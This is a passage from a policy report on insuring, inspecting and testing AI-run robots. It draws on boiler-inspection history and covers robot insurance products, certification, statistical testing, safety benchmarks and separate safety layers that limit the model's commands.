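Under the Machinery Regulation, the Commission can add a type of machine to the list for compulsory outside checks through a delegated act if the machine poses a serious risk and, for example, lacks harmonised standards. Humanoids already lack such standards. To judge the risk, the Commission must consider past accidents and near misses, but member states report these only every five years, with the next reports due in July 2030. A government that is worried sooner can request an assessment at any time, and the Commission must begin it immediately.

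## Whether insurers will inspect AI-run robots

Insurers in China, Japan, Britain and the United States now sell cover for robots run by AI models. Their published descriptions list what the policies pay for but rarely mention inspecting the robot. The Hartford company sold boiler inspection and insurance together from 1866. Robot insurers will do the same only if inspections save them more than they cost, and for many robots they probably won't.

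### When insurance makes companies more careful

Insurance creates moral hazard, as the Manchester association feared. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when an insurer's efforts to prevent accidents more than make up for this. An insurer can inspect, charge careless customers more, refuse to cover them or pay for safety research. Trout argues that these efforts reduce accidents overall only where companies would be too careless even without insurance, since otherwise the insurer has nothing to correct. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells insurance for AI, and applies the theory to the developers of the most advanced AI models, but its main conditions also fit robots.

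Some companies take too little care because they could never pay for the harm they might cause. Suppose a robot start-up with $20 million in assets has a 1% chance each year of an accident that would cost $100 million. The expected harm is $1 million a year, but the company can lose only its $20 million, so its own expected loss is $200,000. It would turn down a $500,000 improvement that removed the risk, even though the improvement would prevent $1 million in expected harm each year. If the law made the company insure the full $100 million, the insurer would have to charge at least $1 million a year. The company would then gain by making the improvement, provided the insurer noticed and cut the premium. Without such a law, it would not buy the cover, because it would be paying for losses it would never bear. Trout cites studies of environmental damage that found this carelessness in practice,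 and evidence that compulsory insurance can reduce it.

Trout expects insurers to make less difference to accidents that hurt a product's users than to accidents that hurt other people. Buyers may avoid a product that is known to hurt its users, which gives the company a reason to be careful. People who never bought the product have no such influence, so insurers have more carelessness to correct. Competition can also discourage safety research, because rivals can copy results that one company paid for. Insurers sometimes solve this by sharing the cost. For example, American car insurers fund IIHS, the institute that compared Waymo's crashes with those of human drivers.

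Competition may push insurers to prevent losses so that they can charge less. But in a new market, Trout writes, insurers usually sell small, limited policies and wait for claims, and some undercharge to win customers and collect data faster.

An insurer must also be able to see how careful its customer is. Trout describes a study of American drivers who let their insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount. They were safer to begin with, and they became 30% safer under monitoring. The study separated the effect of monitoring from the tendency of careful people to sign up for it, and nobody managed to do the same for boiler inspection.

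Even an insurer with full information about a robot's risks may not try to make the robot safer. A liability insurer loses money on successful claims, and it can reduce those losses by preventing accidents or by making claims harder to win. Trout cites research on cyber insurance that found lawyers hired through the insurer kept damaging information hidden. A robot insurer could similarly advise a company to keep fewer logs.

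Insurers also work hardest on large risks. Industry insiders told Trout that policies above about $100 million get a disproportionate share of attention. Similarly, studies found that pollution insurance sometimes made companies more careless about small, frequent leaks but seems to have reduced rare, expensive ones. The known injuries from humanoids and delivery robots are small by comparison, which is a reason to expect little from insurers for now.

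### Home robots, factories and delivery fleets

| | Home-robot maker | Factory owner | Delivery fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can it pay for a serious accident? | A start-up may not be able to | Usually | Depends on the company |
| Who is likely to get hurt? | The buyer's household and visitors | Employees | Passers-by |
| Can an insurer see how careful it is? | At the maker, but hardly in homes | Yes, on a visit | Yes, from logs and the control room |
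| How do insurers compete? | On price, for household policies | Partly on engineering advice, for large accounts | On price and access to data |

The cost of a visit rules out inspection in homes. Suppose one home robot in 1,000 causes a $20,000 claim each year. The insurer expects to pay $20 a year per robot, so it will not send an engineer to each home for $200. Inspecting the maker makes more sense, because one policy can cover everything it sells. An insurer could examine the maker's tests, complaint records and process for releasing software updates. But it would learn little about the stairs, toddlers and hot pans in each home, which greatly affect whether someone gets hurt.

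Factories are the closest match to the boiler business. A large manufacturer can pay its claims and already has insurers' engineers on site for other equipment. Workers' compensation pays regardless of fault, so its insurer saves money only if injuries are fewer or milder. Most past robot deaths happened during maintenance, and an inspector can check whether workers lock off the power before they go in.

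Delivery fleets may benefit most from inspection. Their robots mostly injure bystanders, so customers put little pressure on the operator to prevent accidents. Inspection is also cheap because one company runs many robots with the same software. At the claim rate assumed for home robots, a fleet of 2,700 robots, about the size of Starship's, would cost its insurer $54,000 a year. A $10,000 review of the fleet's logs and remote operators would pay for itself if it cut those losses by 19%.

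Upstream, a company backed by two insurers, is preparing to supply this kind of checking. It monitors connected vehicles for carmakers, using data each vehicle already sends to build a profile of how it normally behaves. In October 2026 it announced that it would extend the service to robots and drones, according to *When A Hacked Robot Breaks Something, Which Policy Pays?* (Hinton, 2026). Its chief executive, Yoav Levy, told Hinton that a hacked robot, one with faulty software and one that somebody set up wrongly can all cause the same damage. Levy is selling the service, but because each cause may fall under a different policy, insurers have a reason to want robot data even if they care little about prevention.

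The owners of the robots that have hurt spectators in China, mostly small rental and exhibition businesses, fall outside all three columns of the table. A robot may cost less than 10,000 yuan (about $1,400), while the family in Xiangyang asked for 150,000 yuan. An owner with few other assets has little reason to insure, and an insurer has little to gain from inspecting a single cheap machine. American sawmills were in much the same position with their boilers.

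### Excluding AI from ordinary policies

Most companies that use AI have never bought AI insurance. If they have cover, it comes from general policies that neither mention AI nor exclude it, which insurers call silent cover. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that most insurers' exposure to AI agents, software that plans and acts with little supervision, is silent. Insurers have therefore charged nothing for this risk and had little reason to examine it.

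Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers asked American state regulators to let them exclude AI-related damage from general liability policies, and regulators approved more than 80% of the requests, according to PYMNTS's *Insurers Face a New Risk From Autonomous Robots*. The Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording in the United States, has introduced exclusions for generative AI. Depending on how broadly the exclusion is worded, a shop's policy may no longer pay when its robot hits a customer.

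HSB, the former Hartford company and now part of the German reinsurer Munich Re, sells insurance that covers accidents caused by AI-run robots. Its example is a cleaning robot that misreads its surroundings and collides with a customer. HSB announced the product in March 2026 for small and medium-sized businesses. It covers injuries, property damage and claims over advertising, and customers get it as an addition to other insurers' policies, subject to regulators' approval. HSB did not mention inspections in its announcement, which is unsurprising because a small add-on policy leaves little money for an engineer's visit.

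HSB still employs more than 600 inspectors and engineers and carries out hundreds of thousands of inspections a year in the United States. One customer, which makes aluminium products at four plants with precision robots, chose HSB partly for its "jurisdictional inspections", HSB's term for inspections that state or local law requires, as for boilers. That isn't evidence that HSB examines the robots.

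### Policies written for robots

Chinese insurers were early to cover robots. In October 2025 China Pacific Insurance (CPIC) introduced what (Re)in Asia (2025) calls the country's first insurance product for the commercial use of humanoid robots. Ping An and PICC, two other large insurers, also launched robot policies that autumn, as Zhang (2025) describes in *Chinese Insurers Roll Out Policies for Humanoid Robots*. Later products tied cover to leasing and to particular manufacturers. The table compares some of the policies on sale.

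| Insurer | Market and start | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| CPIC | China, October 2025 | Damage to the robot, injuries to others and damage to property, priced by the day, week or month |
| PICC | Suzhou, China, November 2025 | Injuries caused by delivery robots, up to 1 million yuan (about $140,000) |
| Tokio Marine & Nichido | Japan, November 2026 | Repairs, injuries and damage to others, and replacement workers or robots |
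| Tokio Marine HCC | Britain, autumn 2026 | Theft, damage, liability and malfunction of humanoids at home |

The Japanese policy costs about 20% more than conventional industrial cover, according to PYMNTS's *Insurers Price Robots by the Day, Robotaxis by the Mile* (2026). With so few past claims, the insurer probably set that figure more by judgement than by calculation. The British details come from Beinsure's *Tokio Marine HCC launches first humanoid robot home insurance* (2026). In the United States, Axis Insurance covers injuries and damage caused by errors in how a robot's AI navigates or perceives its surroundings, and production lost when a software update disables a robot.

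These policies could pay for most of the injuries reported so far. The Xiangyang family's claim was less than a sixth of PICC's limit. However, insurers cover different causes. PICC covers crashes caused by faulty algorithms and cyberattacks but excludes deliberate malicious manipulation, while CPIC covers "abnormal operation". Whether a victim of a hacked robot is paid could therefore depend on which insurer the owner chose.

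Zhang describes early forms of inspection. CPIC assesses mechanical risk using simulated human behaviour. Insurers also form joint teams with manufacturers to work out why a robot failed, because an outsider often can't tell an operator's mistake from a software defect without the robot's internal data. But these teams examine robots after accidents. Wang Peng, a researcher at the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences, told Zhang that premiums were too low because they didn't sufficiently reflect how often robots work. An operator who pays the same daily price for a quiet exhibition and a crowded dance show saves no money by choosing the safer event.

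Buyers can create demand for insurance before any law does. A Chinese robot maker said that customers in Europe and Australia insist on insurance before they will use its robots (An, 2025, *Chinese Insurers Move Into Robot Liability Market*). If those customers also asked for proof of inspection, makers would have a reason to pay for inspections.

### AIUC-1 and the example of Underwriters Laboratories

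Trout's employer, AIUC, sells something closer to the Hartford model, but for software. AIUC launched in July 2025 with $15 million from investors and a plan to build insurance, audits and certification for AI agents (Fortune, 2025). Its private standard, AIUC-1, covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and risks to society.

To earn a certificate, a company undergoes an audit of its policies and technical safeguards, and its agents are tested with thousands of simulated attacks. Testers try, for example, to talk an agent out of its safeguards or get it to invent facts. LRQA, an assurance company that works with AIUC, says certified companies face such simulations every quarter. AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate, while Schellman, the first accredited auditor, collects evidence on the company's practices. InsurTech Insights' *ElevenLabs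 Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* reports that ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, was the first company to get a policy backed by the certificate.

AIUC therefore writes the standard, tests against it, issues the certificate and sells the insurance. The Hartford company also combined these roles, and defended this on the grounds that it paid when its inspectors were wrong. That defence works for AIUC only to the extent that it bears the losses itself, and AIUC ties its cover to the Lloyd's of London insurance market. If other insurers carry most of the risk, AIUC may gain more from issuing certificates than it loses from certificates that prove wrong.

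An insurer could not learn from AIUC-1 whether a humanoid notices a child or how hard its arm hits, so a standard for robots would need physical tests too. Trout and colleagues recommend Underwriters Laboratories as the precedent. Insurers founded it in 1894 to deal with the new hazards of electricity. It tested products, so insurers did not each have to work out which wires and fittings caused fires. Product testing suits robots better than house-to-house inspection, because thousands of robots share a design and often the same software.

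Fire insurers had a strong reason to pay for such work, since their existing policies covered electrical fires. AI exclusions weaken that reason, because an insurer that has removed AI from its ordinary policies saves little by making robots safer. The exclusions may therefore make a shared robot laboratory less likely, even as they push customers to buy separate AI cover.

Trout and colleagues also warn that insurers' usual method of starting small and learning from claims will not work for AI agents. They estimate that the length of tasks agents can complete doubles about every four months, so past claims soon describe systems that nobody uses. They want insurers to use test scores in place of claims data. For robots, this would help only if the scores predicted accidents, and insurers would need data from some accidents to check that.

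### What could make robots uninsurable

Insurers have too few claims to set a price confidently. An insurer that has seen ten claims can say only that its customers' true average is probably between about 5 and 18. It may not know the number of robots either. Garlick's *Insurance wordings weren't built for robots that think for themselves* cites a Chinese industry body's count of more than 40,000 humanoids delivered in China in the first half of 2026. Counterpoint's estimate for the whole world over the first nine months was lower, at about 38,000. Insurers can price rare events without many claims by modelling the causes, as they do for hurricanes and nuclear plants. But they normally pay for that work only when a single disaster could be very expensive, and small robot policies don't justify the expense.

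A robot can also change after an inspector has approved it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, write that an audit of an advanced AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, whereas British factories had up to 14 months between boiler examinations. Boilers changed too, as when somebody tightened the safety valve at Morewood Lake, but one overnight software update can alter every robot a company has sold. An insurer could require notice of each update or cover only the versions it has tested. Either condition would delay repairs to dangerous software as well as risky new features, so a sensible policy would exempt urgent fixes.

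Shared software is the hardest of these problems because it undermines the calculations insurers rely on. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 robots, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance a year of causing a $50,000 claim.

| | Robots fail separately | One flaw makes them all fail |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost a year | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Typical year | About 10 claims | No claims |
| Bad year | More than 20 claims about once in 600 years | 10,000 claims, or $500 million, once in 1,000 years |

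The average cost is the same, but in the second case the insurer needs access to $500 million to pay claims. It would also see no claims in most years and might conclude that the robots were safe. Real fleets fall somewhere between the two columns, because a flaw usually causes harm only in certain situations. For example, Waymo's cars did not all enter construction zones at once.

Trout finds that insurers have generally priced rare risks well once they knew what to look for, but that unforeseen risks have caused ruinous losses and sudden withdrawals of cover, as after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Because robots in a fleet share software, one flaw could affect them all and make insurers leave the market just when operators needed cover most. Shared software also makes a good inspection unusually valuable, since finding one flaw protects every robot that has it. Insurers may therefore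 inspect a fleet's software carefully but refuse to cover fleet-wide failures.

### Laws that would change the answer

Compulsory liability insurance would also apply to companies that could never pay for the harm they cause. Some driverless cars already need it. PYMNTS counts 38 American states with liability insurance rules for them, with minimums from $750,000 in Arkansas to $5 million in California. Similar rules for robots in public places would make an injured child's family much more likely to be paid, and would force Chinese-style rental operators to find an insurer or leave the business.

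Compulsory cover would not necessarily lead to inspection. Most American drivers must have insurance, but insurers seldom inspect their cars. Trout cites one study of American traffic deaths that found strong evidence of moral hazard from car insurance. Trout proposes requiring developers of advanced AI to insure only against catastrophes, preferably through a specialised insurer that they own together. This would not suit robot injuries, which are smaller and more frequent. A modest minimum level of compulsory cover, with premiums based on the robots' logged behaviour, seems more promising for those injuries.

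Strict liability, which makes a company pay for harm even if it was not negligent, would push insurers to spend money on preventing accidents. If the victim doesn't have to prove carelessness, the company gains much less by hiding a log, and the insurer has to reduce accidents to reduce claims. Trout favours clear, strict liability for this reason. Naming in advance who pays also helps, so that the maker, the software supplier and the operator don't spend years blaming one another.

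A directive the EU adopted in 2024 counts software as a product under its strict liability rules, and applies to products newly sold from 9 December 2026. The victim must still show that the product was defective. If an operator started a robot's spinning kick too close to a kindergarten class, the robot might have worked as designed, and the operator would not be liable under these rules. Strict liability for operators of robots in public would cover such cases.

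However, Trout notes that courts can hold insurers responsible for doing serious safety work badly, which discourages them from offering it. A law that put liability on the operator alone would remove that deterrent, but also a reason to inspect properly. After the Brockton explosion, it would have been hard to tell whether an inspector had been careless or had inspected carefully and been unable to find the crack.

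Boiler history suggests a more direct requirement: make inspection compulsory and let insurers carry it out, as Britain's 1901 law did. HSB's large inspection business today also depends on such laws. A government could require robots that perform or work among the public to be inspected every year and after any major software change, and accept an insurer's report in place of an official's. Insurers would then have paying customers for inspection even where expected claims are too small to justify it.

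## Whether a robot run by an AI model can be tested like a boiler

Engineers can test a robot's body much as they test a boiler, but they have no comparable test for what its AI model will do. The most promising solution is to put a simpler safety system between the model and the motors, and test that system instead. Such systems prevent many collisions but do much less about the model's bad judgement.

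### What a boiler test depends on

A boiler code was possible because boilers have one measurable load, a known breaking point and designs that change slowly. Testers could also test a boiler above its working pressure, as the steamboat law of 1852 required, and inspectors could find most defects. Most of these features also apply to a robot's body, but hardly any apply to the AI model that runs it.

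| | Boiler | Robot's body | Robot's AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load | Pressure | Force, speed, weight carried | Anything the cameras see or people say |
| Breaking point | Calculated from the plate | Calculated or measured | Unknown |
| Test beyond normal use | 1.5 times working pressure | Heavier loads, harder pushes | Harder scenes, which prove little about easier ones |
| Design changes | Over decades | Over years | Over weeks or months |
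| Defects | Mostly visible, except hidden cracks | Worn brakes, gears and batteries | Not visible in the model's numbers |

The load on a model is hard to define because scenes can be difficult in many ways. In *ForesightSafety-VLA*, Lyu, Sun and colleagues (2026) varied the layout of simulated scenes, the wording of instructions and the camera images. Tighter layouts and degraded images made the models much less safe. Ordinary rewording made little difference, but ambiguous or malicious instructions had a larger effect. A tester would have to cover all these conditions and their combinations.

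A model also gives little warning before it fails. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) analysed thousands of simulated runs and found that when a robot pushed too hard, the excess force typically lasted a fifth of a second or less, with little gradual build-up. A rusting boiler plate, by contrast, thins over years, so an inspector can measure how much strength remains.

A hydrostatic test works because a boiler shell that holds 165 psi will also hold 110. A robot that passes a test in a hard scene won't necessarily pass in an easier one. The models that Lyu and colleagues tested did worse on average as layouts got harder, but a robot that avoids a toddler in a cluttered room might still miss one in an empty room with a shiny floor.

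An inspector can find a thin plate in a boiler but can't pick out a bad number among the millions or billions that training sets in a model. The closest parallel is the hidden crack at Brockton. Rule-makers responded to it by requiring a different joint in new boilers. Regulators could likewise forbid designs in which a model alone controls the motors, even if they can't tell which models have flaws.

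### What engineers can test on the body

Rules like the boiler code still suit a robot's hardware. A tester can have the arm push against a sensor and record the greatest force its motors can produce. If small motors or a slipping clutch keep that force below the limit, no model can make the arm push harder than the limit allows. Speed needs a separate limit, because a moving arm can hit harder than its motors can push.

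Braking distance grows with the square of speed. The arm in the earlier example travels 0.15 metres while stopping from 1 metre per second, so with the same braking force it would need 0.6 metres to stop from 2 metres per second. A tester can measure the stopping distance at top speed with the heaviest permitted load. Laboratories can also overcharge, crush and heat sample batteries far beyond normal use.

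Testers could measure a kind of factor of safety even for falling, by pushing a standing humanoid harder and harder until it fell. If it fell at three times the hardest push expected in a crowd, its factor would be 3. But balance depends on software, often a trained network, so the result would hold only for the version tested.

A robot can pass all these tests and still do something dangerous. In one of Lyu and colleagues' simulated runs, an arm lifted a pot without exceeding the force limit but spent about 40% of the run too close to something hot.

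### How many robots a statistical test would need

The alternative to a physical test is to run many robots and count the failures. If there are no failures in n independent trials, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, a result statisticians call the rule of three. If each trial fails with probability p, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−np). That chance drops to 5% when np is about 3, so a rate above 3/n would very probably have produced at least one failure.

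Insured British boilers had about 2 explosions per 10,000 a year. If that rate is the target for robots, setting 3/n equal to 0.0002 gives an n of 15,000, so the robots would have to run for 15,000 robot-years without a serious failure. If the maker changes the software every month and a tester judges each version separately, all 15,000 robot-years must fit into one month. That takes 180,000 robots, almost five times the number of humanoids that makers shipped worldwide in the first nine months of 2026.

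A robot would need to be much safer than the target to have a good chance of passing. One exactly as safe as an insured boiler would average three failures in 15,000 robot-years, and would have only a 5% chance of finishing the test without a failure. A robot ten times safer would pass about 74% of the time. Allowing one failure would lengthen the test to about 23,700 robot-years.

The trials must also resemble real use. A million hours in dry warehouses will not reveal a flaw that appears only on wet stairs. Waymo's 271 million driverless miles are strong evidence about its cars on the streets where they operate, but those miles span years of software changes, so they are weaker evidence of whether the next update will be safe.

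### What the new benchmarks measure

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers compare models. With a simulated benchmark, they can run thousands of trials quickly and count unsafe behaviour that causes no injury, which is much more common than injury.

Fan and colleagues scored 24 robot models against measurable limits, including 200 newtons of contact force, 87 newton-metres of torque at a joint, 15 degrees of tilt for an object being carried, and 5 millimetres of movement for an object the robot should leave alone. Fifteen models completed more than 90% of their tabletop tasks, but each broke at least one limit in 18% to 28% of runs. In simulated kitchens, the robots broke a limit in 38% to 56% of successful runs.

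Some of these violations are trivial, such as nudging a salt shaker by 6 millimetres. In one kitchen task, every successful run by every model broke a limit, so the task itself may require the contact. But the scenes contained no people, so the test could not detect danger to people, which matters most. Simulated contact forces can also be inaccurate, although 4 of 26 successful runs were unsafe in a small trial with a real arm. Fan and colleagues say that their limits are not thresholds for certifying hardware.

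Even a perfect score would not rule out rare accidents. Each model had 800 tabletop runs. If a model passed all of them, its failure rate could still be as high as 0.375% by the rule of three. At that rate, a home robot doing ten such tasks a day might break a limit about once every 27 days.

The studies disagree about whether more capable models are safer. Lyu and colleagues fully scored four models and found that the strongest was also the safest, though 12.5% of its successes were unsafe, compared with 37.5% for the weakest. In the kitchens, Fan and colleagues compared five models whose success rates ranged from 43% to 82%, and all five stayed within the limits in about half their runs. The model with the most successes ranked sixth of nine for safety. A maker therefore can't assume that a more capable model will be safer.

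The design of a test can hide failures too. *Successful but Unsafe* (2026) points out that simulators for robots that follow spoken or written directions commonly let the robot slide along an obstacle after hitting it, so the robot can still reach its destination and score well.

Benchmarks can help makers improve their models. Fan and colleagues used their limits to train one model further, and its average share of safe runs rose from 85.0% to 90.8%. But if makers train on a regulator's limits, the regulator will need test scenes the makers have not seen.

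### Leveson's comparison with steam engines

In *High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software*, the software-safety researcher Leveson (1992) argued that software engineers were repeating the boiler makers' mistakes. Computers had improved faster than methods for writing dependable programs, just as steam engines had improved faster than the understanding of boilers. Safety valves and fusible plugs worked less well than people had hoped because engineers did not yet know why boilers exploded and had assumed that operators would be careful. Leveson thought that many methods for making software safe were just as untested, and that investigators were still too ready to blame operators for accidents caused by bad design.

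Leveson did not want to stop engineers from using computers. James Watt had opposed high-pressure steam as dangerous, which only delayed its use. Leveson preferred the approach of Elihu Thomson, an electrical inventor who thought high voltage was dangerous but worked on devices to make it safer.

Leveson advised keeping safety devices simple and separate from the controls. A Canadian nuclear plant used about 6,000 lines of code to shut down its reactor, few enough for engineers to check thoroughly. The system then proposed for Britain's Sizewell B plant had 100,000 lines and combined control with shutdown. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, showed the danger of relying on software alone. Its designers had removed the usual hardware interlocks, and Leveson counts seven accidents with massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. The maker then added hardware safety devices.

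Leveson also distinguished reliability from safety. A machine can do what its designers intended every time and still be dangerous, like a robot that accurately copies a kick.

The paper sometimes oversimplifies the history. Leveson credits enforced standards for Britain having fewer boiler deaths than the United States in 1905 (14 against 383), but doesn't say how many boilers either country had.

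Some of the advice is also dated. It was written for programs that people write line by line and others can read. Leveson wanted more research into programmers' mistakes, but a robot model can go wrong because its training left out a situation, even if every programmer did their job well. At the time, Leveson could also attribute the low number of computer accidents to engineers' caution about putting computers in charge of dangerous machines.

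The paper's case for separate safety devices has lasted better. IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* reprinted the paper for safety engineers in 2021, 29 years after it first appeared, when AI models that run robots were only beginning to make that advice urgent again.

### Safety layers that limit the model

A safety layer is a separate program that checks each movement before the motors carry it out. It uses cameras or other sensors to estimate where obstacles are, and calculates a number h that is positive in free space and falls to zero at the edge of the forbidden region. It then chooses the movement closest to the model's command that satisfies

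rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

where α is a constant that sets how cautiously the robot approaches. If h is a distance and α is 10 per second, the robot may close a gap of 10 centimetres at up to 1 metre per second, but a gap of 1 centimetre at only 0.1. It slows as it gets closer, whatever the model commands.

An early version, *VLSA* (2025), mainly protected against the robot's hand hitting things. *VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) extended the protection to the whole arm and anything it holds. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) covered the hand, wrist and forearm and followed obstacles as they moved.

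| | Wilkinson and colleagues, simulation | Agarwal, simulation | Agarwal, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions without the layer | 77% of runs | 66% of runs | 11 of 16 runs |
| Collisions with it | 9% | 27% | 3 of 16 |
| Tasks completed without it | 49% | 63% | 13 of 16 |
| Tasks completed with it | 56% | 61% | 11 of 16 |

The two simulations are not directly comparable because Wilkinson and colleagues had noiseless sensing of the scene, while Agarwal estimated the positions of moving hazards from camera images. Both counted very slight disturbances as collisions. In a test of navigating robots, *Successful but Unsafe* reports that a similar guard cut the number of steps that ended in a collision by 62% to 98% and also raised the success rate.

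These are large improvements, but 3 contacts in 16 runs would be unacceptable if the obstacle were a child. Wilkinson and colleagues explain that their layer can't avoid an obstacle the sensors never see, and that a held object may slip outside the protected region. On a real arm, an object can also get through if it moves faster than the sensors update or faster than the arm can dodge. More worryingly, Agarwal's system carries out the model's original command if it finds no movement that satisfies the rule. A machine for use near people should slow down or stop safely instead.

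The layer also needs to be told what to avoid. Agarwal uses an AI model to name the hazard, and in 6 of 624 runs the model named the wrong object, so the layer protected that object instead. *VLPSA* has the opposite problem of determining what the robot may touch, since a robot that avoided every object could not pick anything up.

AI models are poor substitutes for this kind of geometry. In *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration*, Wang (2026) asked three models that interpret images whether a robot was in a collision or about to have one. The best score on either task was 56%. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) describes learned safety filters whose limits are stated in words. When these filters worked from images, the robot still collided in 46% to 72% of trials on two tasks.

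An inspector can test a safety layer based on distance, speed and force. The inspector can put a padded dummy in the robot's path, command the arm to hit it at full speed, and see whether the arm stops. The inspector can then repeat the test with a dark dummy, a small one or one that moves suddenly. These tests would find many faults in the sensors and brakes without anyone having to understand the model.

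It would not settle whether the robot should hand someone a knife or leave a stove on. Lyu and colleagues argue that safety depends on how well the model perceives and plans, and can't come from a filter alone. Agarwal's results partly support this. In tests with stationary hazards, the share of runs in which the robot avoided the hazard but failed its task rose from 1.5% to 21.9% when the layer guarded the hand, wrist and forearm. Stopping is usually better than hitting someone, but a robot that stops while moving a hot pan still needs a safe way to finish.

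### Testing again after an update

An update meant to improve a robot can make it less safe. In Fan and colleagues' tabletop tests, version N1.6 of the GR00T model broke a limit in 21.6% of runs, and N1.7 did so in 28.0%. Each version had 800 runs, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. N1.7 also completed slightly fewer tasks.

Even a change of settings can affect a robot's safety and performance. Agarwal cut the time a model needed to choose its movements from 343 to 177 milliseconds by trimming its input and halving the number of calculation steps, without retraining it. Collisions with stationary hazards rose by 1.75 percentage points. Collisions with moving hazards barely changed (22.9% against 22.4%), but the robot completed about 4 percentage points fewer tasks. A rule that required new tests only after retraining would miss such changes.

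The European rules already discussed may not require a new assessment for updates the maker planned. A better rule for robots would depend on which part changed. If a maker altered the safety layer, sensors or brakes, an inspector would repeat the physical tests. If only the model changed, the maker would rerun a large set of simulated tasks, including some that the regulator chose and kept secret, and would have to explain any result that got worse.

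This division works only if the layer protects people about equally well no matter which model sends the commands. Agarwal's moving-hazard result is encouraging, but it compares two settings of one model. Regulators would want the same evidence from several models before letting a maker skip the physical tests.

Makers could also release each update to a small group of robots first. If 1,000 robots ran it for a month without a serious accident, that would be about 83 robot-years, and the rule of three would put the serious accident rate below about 360 per 10,000 robots a year. That limit is 180 times the rate for insured British boilers, so a trial that size could catch only faults that cause frequent accidents.
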